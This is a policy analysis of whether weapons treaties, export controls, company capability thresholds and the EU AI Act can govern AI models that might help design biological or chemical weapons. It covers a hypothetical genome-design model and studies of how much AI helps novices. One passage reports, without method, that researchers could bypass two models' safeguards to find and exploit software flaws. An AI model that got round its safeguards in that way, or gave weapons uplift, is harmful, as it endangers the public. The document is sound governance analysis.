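Most of these signs would appear in a company's records, which neither the OPCW nor the police normally see. A tool that runs on someone's own computer may leave no records with the supplier. Many innocent people will also show some of the signs. Drug companies, for example, make new molecules quickly and often prefer not to reveal which ones, so an unusual query is weak evidence unless something else about the customer looks suspicious. The list would be much more useful if national laws told suppliers when to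 report a customer and to whom.

Half of the sixteen recommendations concern the OPCW's own inspections, staff and computer systems. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit declarations use non-standard formats, including handwriting, which staff must enter by hand. Software that could read these documents would help inspectors notice when one country's declared exports do not match another's declared imports. It would improve the inspection of chemicals but would not give the OPCW authority over AI models.

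### The biological convention's unfinished science body

The BWC has no inspectorate and no standing scientific board that could produce a similar report. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, has tested what a scientific body might do. In February 2024 it brought together experts from all five UN regional groups in Trieste to simulate a meeting on the benefits and risks of AI. Its *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept.

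BWC members are holding the substantive negotiations in a working group they set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including verification and scientific developments, and decides by consensus. It was supposed to adopt its report in December 2025 but could not finish, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Two more sessions followed in February and August 2026.

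UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a proposed science mechanism with two parts, an open-ended body in which many members can take part and a smaller reporting committee for the technical work. Specialists at an event it helped to organise in August agreed that the mechanism should be strictly advisory. They also discussed the OPCW's board, whose 25 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

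By the end of the August session, negotiators had provisionally agreed on much of the mechanism's design. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), it would report to members every year and give each review conference a five-year compilation. It could also set up temporary groups on particular subjects, which would suit a fast-moving subject like AI. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that such capabilities were outpacing governments' ability to prevent their misuse.

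The remaining disputes are mostly about power and money rather than AI. Members disagree about sanctions and export restrictions, who may contribute to a fund to support cooperation, and how far the new bodies' decisions should require consensus. A consensus rule could make the science mechanism less useful, because if every government had to approve a scientific finding, any one of them could suppress an inconvenient warning about AI. Speakers at the UNIDIR event suggested that a report can be more useful if it records disagreements openly.

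According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), 93.5 per cent of the draft text had formal or informal agreement by late August, but any member can withdraw its agreement to any paragraph until everyone accepts the whole document. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, but the United States also held out on several points in August. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

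The working group's tenth and last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. He also noted that the BWC still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports.

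The working group's report then goes to the review conference in 2027. Meyer has warned that the group's decisions may need to be ready for immediate use there, or some might have to wait for the next conference in 2032. A scientific body that first met in 2032 would be of little help with the models governments are worried about now. Even if members agree in time, the new body could only advise them, not inspect a laboratory or rule that a model violates the convention.

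### Whether a test of purpose is enough

Borkar and colleagues argue that technology, including AI, has outpaced the BWC's definition and left an "accountability vacuum". Bijl and colleagues agree that AI has increased the risks, but they defend the definition because it depends on purpose and so does not go out of date.

The defence is convincing for weapons. To infect or poison people, somebody needs an agent or a chemical as well as a file, and once they obtain it the ban applies, whether the idea came from a model, a textbook or a colleague. The ban also covers substances that no human would have thought of. A treaty that banned models above some level of ability would need constant revision, much like the toxicity limits that the CWC's negotiators eventually abandoned.

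The purpose test works much less well as a control on the models themselves. An official can compare the amount of chlorine a waterworks holds with the amount of water it treats, but a published model may have thousands of users in dozens of countries, each with a different purpose, and nobody has a list of them. Quantity doesn't help separate legitimate users from dangerous ones either, because a vaccine maker and a murderer each need only one copy. And if the ban first applies when somebody acquires an agent, it applies too late to stop the model from helping them acquire it.

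Adding "computer code" to Article I, as Borkar and colleagues propose, would solve only a small part of this problem. If the article still required items to be designed for hostile use, the weapons ministry's model might become a prohibited item that a later government would have to destroy. But a tool designed for vaccine research would remain lawful, however useful it was to an attacker. Removing that requirement would ban the vaccine tool as well.

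Members could try to identify models of a "type" that no peaceful purpose justifies, but it is hard to think of a good example because a model's capabilities rarely show what its owner wants it for. Even a model built only to predict how poisonous a chemical is could help a hospital treat a patient or a factory choose a safer ingredient.

Governments faced the same problem with chemicals and added Schedules and export licences to the purpose test. Both apply to goods that, like most AI models, have mostly peaceful uses. Neither convention has an equivalent system for models, and members could not create one just by reinterpreting the word "weapon".

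## Attempts to define dangerous AI capabilities

To control AI models as they control fermenters and precursors, governments would have to specify which models the rules cover. Some existing rules have covered software that runs a listed machine, and others have covered the weights of very large models. One covers laboratory instruments that produce training data. Companies and the European Union (EU) have instead tried to measure what a model can do.

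Suppose a small American company trains a model to write virus genomes for gene therapy, in which harmless viruses carry working genes into a patient's cells. Training takes 10^24 calculations. The company publishes the weights so that hospitals can use the model. Somebody could later try to adapt it to design harmful viruses.

| Rule | Does it apply to this model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
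| Australia Group entry for synthesizer software, 2021 | Probably not, because the company did not design the model for a listed machine | In force |
| US reporting rule for AI models, 2023 | Yes, because training took more than 10^23 calculations on biological data | The government revoked it in January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights, January 2025 | No, because the training run was too small and the weights are public | The government never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
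| US export rule on laboratory instruments, January 2025 | No, although it may limit who can collect similar data | It took effect in January 2025 |
| AI companies' own capability thresholds | Only if this company adopts one | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Probably not, because the model only writes genomes | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties |

### Software that runs a listed machine

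The 2021 entry applies to software that is designed for a listed DNA synthesizer and can design and build working pieces of DNA. The gene therapy model can design them, but its developers made it to produce sequences as text, which a user can send to any synthesizer or DNA supplier. The model was not designed for a listed synthesizer, so the entry does not cover it.

A genome-design model raises much the same worry as synthesizer software, but the entry treats a program as an accessory to a machine. This approach works better against the danger of someone hacking a benchtop synthesizer's software to evade its screening for dangerous sequences, which one respondent described in comments recorded in the Federal Register.

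If the company built its model into the control program of a listed synthesizer, so that a user could ask for a gene and the machine would make it, the program would need a licence. A developer could avoid this by selling the model and the control program separately. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other programs, could then pass the sequences from the model to the control program.

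It is also unclear whether weights are software. The Australia Group defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a "sequence of instructions to carry out a process", while weights are numbers that a program reads. Even if weights count as software, the group's controls exempt software in the public domain, and this company has published its weights.

A government could instead try to control the model as technology. The group's examples of technical data include "models", listed between diagrams and formulae. The American rules use the same word, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces it to at least 1996, well before today's AI models.

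A bigger obstacle is that "technology" has to be specific information about a product. A general chatbot might be able to write instructions for producing a listed virus, but it can also write poems and give tax advice, so it is hard to describe the whole model file as information about the virus. A model that a laboratory had trained only on its private production records for one listed pathogen would fit the definition much better.

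### Model weights above a computing threshold

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that made model weights themselves a controlled item. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of "closed" models if training had taken more than 10^26 calculations.

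Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's large exceptions. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could send their model weights to most destinations without applying for a license. Models with public weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best public ones.

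A computing threshold is useful for the same reason as a threshold for a fermenter's capacity in litres, because officials can check it before anyone uses the product. They can calculate the computing used to train a model from the number of chips and how long they ran. The exemption for weaker closed models was also sensible, since there is little point in requiring a licence for a model worse than one anyone can download for free. But the exemption meant that the effective threshold would rise whenever anyone, in any country, released a stronger model for free download.

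The number of calculations used in training also does not measure a model's biological capabilities. The gene therapy model used a hundredth of the threshold, yet it would be more useful for designing a virus than many larger models that mostly write computer code. An executive order of October 2023 partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report models above this threshold to the Commerce Department but did not need a licence. The threshold applied equally to models of crop genes and models of human viruses. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers went on to build genome models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

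The export rule took much longer to disappear. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the original controls therefore remained legally in effect, even though nobody was enforcing them.

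The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded them on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the control list entry for model weights.

The same rule tightened controls on the chips used to train models. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists developing more effective weapons of mass destruction as one of the uses the bureau wants to prevent.

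This control is better suited to large general models than to biological ones. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the bureau's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips could train the gene therapy model in under six weeks.

### A licence for two named models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled two AI models without an entry on its control list. On 12 June it sent Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The reported concern was hacking, not biology. Another company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws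 and write code to exploit those flaws.

The letter worked like a catch-all control because the government used it to tell one exporter that an unlisted item needed a licence. Officials could do the same for a model they thought had dangerous biological capabilities.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Bove (2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

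The order's legal basis was doubtful. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether an AI company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated remote use of software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power. The letter also did not identify any controlled item whose development, production or use would require the models. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

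The letter relied on a section of a 2018 law about "emerging and foundational technologies". In 2021, a respondent objected that this section did not cover synthesizer software. The bureau replied, according to the Federal Register, that "technologies" there included software and goods as well as information. This reply would help the bureau argue that the law covers an AI model, but not that answering a prompt is an export.

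A letter of this kind is fast and does not need an agreed definition of danger. Without a definition, however, other companies can't tell which ability might lead to the next letter. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish technical parameters in a temporary category of its control list, which would at least let developers check their models against them. Neither method would help much with the gene therapy model, because other people already have copies of its weights.

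### Instruments and training data

The Bureau of Industry and Security also tried to control AI in biology at an earlier stage. A rule that took effect on 16 January 2025 requires licences for advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells at once, and for a type of mass spectrometer designed to analyse whole proteins.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) justifies controlling these instruments, which don't make pathogens or toxins, on the grounds that they produce "large amounts of high-quality biological datasets" that hostile countries might use to train AI. Its examples of military uses for such AI include improving human performance, connecting brains to machines and, last, "possibly biological weapons".

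The entry is easy to apply. A flow cytometer needs a licence for most destinations if it has 26 or more detectors or was specially designed for spectral analysis. Exports to a group of close partners need no licence, and officials normally refuse applications for China. Medical devices that American regulators have cleared for sale are exempt.

The bureau expected about 1,170 more licence applications a year, far more than for peptide synthesizers, although the danger is much more remote. To contribute to a weapon, the cytometer's data would have to improve a model, the model would have to produce a useful design, and somebody would have to make the agent. The Australia Group's equipment list of October 2025 contains neither instrument, so a buyer refused in the United States could look for a supplier in another member country. *Hic Sunt Dracones*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale (2025),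 found that most of the Biden administration's last export rules appeared to escape President Trump's freeze on new regulations.

Controlling the data directly would be more precise. Pannu and colleagues identify a shortage of functional data, which records what a sequence does, as a barrier to better biological models. Many virus genomes are already public, but researchers still have to do experiments to learn how particular mutations affect a virus. This gives governments an opportunity to have reviewers decide who gets the results before they are published.

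*Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, proposes that companies keep hazardous information out of the training of language models. It suggests new classification levels for that information and restrictions on releasing the weights of any system that people could use, "or modify", to discover dangerous toxins.

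The proposal's wording on modification closes an important gap, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. Evo 2 is a genome model with public weights. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, but many of those genomes are public, so someone else could train the model on them. However, almost any model that predicts how molecules behave could be modified to look for poisons, so the proposal might cover most of the software that drug companies use. It would need a limit on how much modification counts.

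Data controls would also raise the same problems as the Dutch bird flu case, because a government would have to decide who may see the data, and do so quickly enough for vaccine makers to still use it.

### Testing what a model can do

Pannu and colleagues recommend assessing models by their capabilities. They take the kinds of experiment that American research policy already treated as risky in 2024, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and give an example of a matching AI capability for each. For experiments that could help a virus evade immunity, the example is the ability to design a virus that does so.

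Under one proposal, testers would look first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic in people or a similar outbreak in animals, plants or the environment. Toxins and germs that do not spread would come later because the harm they do is self-limited. This is a reasonable use of scarce testers, but it would leave most chemical weapons near the bottom of the list. When the proposal was written, only one of the listed capabilities, generating virus variants that can evade immunity, had been fully achieved and confirmed by experiments.

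This approach avoids naming pathogens, so it could cover a model that designs something new, but it is difficult to test for. An examiner can ask a chatbot questions, but a genome model only produces sequences. A laboratory would have to make a dangerous design to find out whether it works, which risks causing the accident that the test should prevent. The American government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure a similar skill on something harmless. For example, a tester might check how well a model redesigns a virus that infects only bacteria, although success would not prove that it could do the same with a human virus.

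AI companies have also written their own thresholds. Pannu and colleagues read early Anthropic documents as setting the threshold at a 25 per cent improvement in accuracy on advanced questions about biological weapons, compared with using Google alone. By 2025 the main thresholds instead described help with a real weapon. The lower threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The higher one covered helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic's lower threshold that year covered helping people with basic technical training, and its higher one covered strengthening a state's weapons programme.

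In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger biological safeguards, because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This was a cautious use of the thresholds, since none had to prove that its model was dangerous before acting. But each company writes its own threshold, tests its own model and can revise both. Words such as "meaningful" also leave a company plenty of room to decide that a profitable model is safe enough.

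### The European code

The EU's AI Act mentions biological risks among the "systemic risks" that general-purpose models may create (Peppin, 2025). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must then assess and reduce those risks.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must consider whether a model could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet those duties in another way.

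The computing threshold works much like the Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It helps officials decide which models to examine, and a separate assessment determines whether a model is dangerous. A model above 10^25 floating-point operations may be harmless, just as a factory that declares a Schedule 3 chemical is usually making plastics.

A specialist biological tool could escape assessment under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models because it is specialised, which is also what makes it useful for designing biology. The Commission's guidance associates general-purpose models with generating text, speech, images or video, so a model that only generates genomes would probably not qualify. The Act also excludes models used exclusively for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues point out.

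### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

Several of these thresholds depend on how much a model helps a novice. Two studies published in February 2026 tried to measure this and got very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, using a harmless virus for tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

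| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded in growing cells, one of those tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. People with AI got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate was also compatible with no benefit.

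The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of biology tasks done entirely on computers. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.6 to 6.9 times). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

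The results are compatible, because knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it by hand, but they would lead to different decisions. A fourfold gain would be far above Anthropic's old threshold of 25 per cent, although the questions were not the same. Under a threshold based on whether novices complete the laboratory work, there would be no clear effect in mid-2025.

Neither study settles what newer models can do. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared six months later, and models have improved greatly since. A government that waited for such a trial before restricting a model would act only after the model had been in use for months. Computer-based tests are quick enough to keep up with new models, but they seem to overstate how much help a person would get in a laboratory. Until someone works out how test scores relate to laboratory results,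 a sensible regulator would treat a high score as a reason to add safeguards and use laboratory trials to correct those safeguards later.

The danger from an AI model depends not only on how much it helps attackers but also on how many people want to attack and what else might stop them, so even a good measurement of help is not enough to estimate danger. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to get from help to danger by estimating yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates. The report stresses that its assumptions need better evidence.

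### Models that operate other models

The tests described so far mostly examine one model at a time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, considers what happens when a general model operates a specialist biological tool. Many such tools are hard to use without training in both biology and computing. A general model can choose the tool, explain it, fix errors or run it by itself. This could give novices access to advanced methods and help experts design something more dangerous than they could before.

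The gene therapy model might pass a test of what novices can do with it, because few novices could operate it. A chatbot that cannot design a genome might also pass, but the two might fail if tested together. The chatbot's developer could test it with a few well-known tools but not with tools that have yet to be published, so the assessment would have to continue after release.

### Choosing between purpose, lists and capability

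The treaties' test of purpose would be the fairest rule for AI, but it works better for a model's users than for the model they share. Lists are much easier to apply. A company can check a computing threshold or a number of detectors before it ships anything, but these numbers are only loosely related to danger.

A model's capabilities are closer to what people fear, for the same reason that a test of function would be the best way to control genes. But capabilities are hard to measure, and they don't separate good uses from bad. For example, the ability to predict which virus variants will escape immunity is valuable to vaccine makers but might also worry an examiner.

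A workable rule would probably combine thresholds, tests and customer checks. A simple threshold could determine which models need testing, with a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The tests could determine which functions need protection, and the company could then check why people want to use those functions. DNA suppliers already do something similar when they screen both the sequence and the customer. An AI developer can check customers only while it controls access to the model, which it no longer does once the weights are public, so the most important decision is whether to publish the weights.

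### The argument over a new agreement

Calls for an international agreement grew in August 2026, after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) considers these calls "disconnected from reality".

Lewis argues that governments reach serious agreements when they share a fear. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded American and Soviet leaders to negotiate over nuclear weapons, but China and Russia now seem unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States. An agreement without China would have limited value, but negotiations that included China might become a way to slow American companies. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He would keep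 the talks small and out of the United Nations, because each additional participant makes agreement harder.

His other objection is that equipment for biological weapons has too many ordinary uses. Earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries. As a warning about remote evidence, he cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. (Lewis describes these as biological weapons, but American officials had alleged that the plant was involved in making nerve agent.)

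The political part of this argument is strong. The Biological Weapons Convention's members have struggled for years to agree even on an advisory science body, and an AI treaty would be harder to agree on. The warning about thresholds also applies to AI, since any government could propose a computing limit just above what its own best model used.

Lewis is less convincing about the danger itself. He thinks AI will make weapons easier to design, but that attackers will still have reason not to use them because germs are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. Those risks may deter a government, but they would not deter someone who wants to cause a pandemic or expects to die in one. He also claims that the only biological attacks have been on a salad bar and a subway car. This overlooks Germany's use of anthrax against livestock in the First World War and Japan's attacks on Chinese cities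 in the Second.

The case for an international agreement starts from the limits of national rules. If one country restricts the release of a dangerous model and another allows it, people in both can download the model. A company that follows the stricter rule also loses business to one that doesn't, so every government has a reason to wait for the others. Pannu and colleagues therefore call for international standards and requirements, but they don't propose a treaty text.

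Governments could make an agreement much narrower than a ban on dangerous AI. They could adopt common tests for biological models and promise not to allow the publication of weights for models that score above a certain level. Compliance would be easier to verify than at breweries, because any government could download a published model and test it. Governments could not use these tests to find a model that a state had trained in secret. For that, they would have to rely on their intelligence services and the existing ban on weapons programmes.

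China might still refuse, particularly if its companies gained more than American ones from publishing their weights. A smaller group of countries could start without China. The Australia Group already has a procedure for adding items, and its controls could cover closed weights and the software that runs them. But it would have to change its public domain exemption to cover models like the gene therapy company's. Neither China nor Russia takes part in the group.
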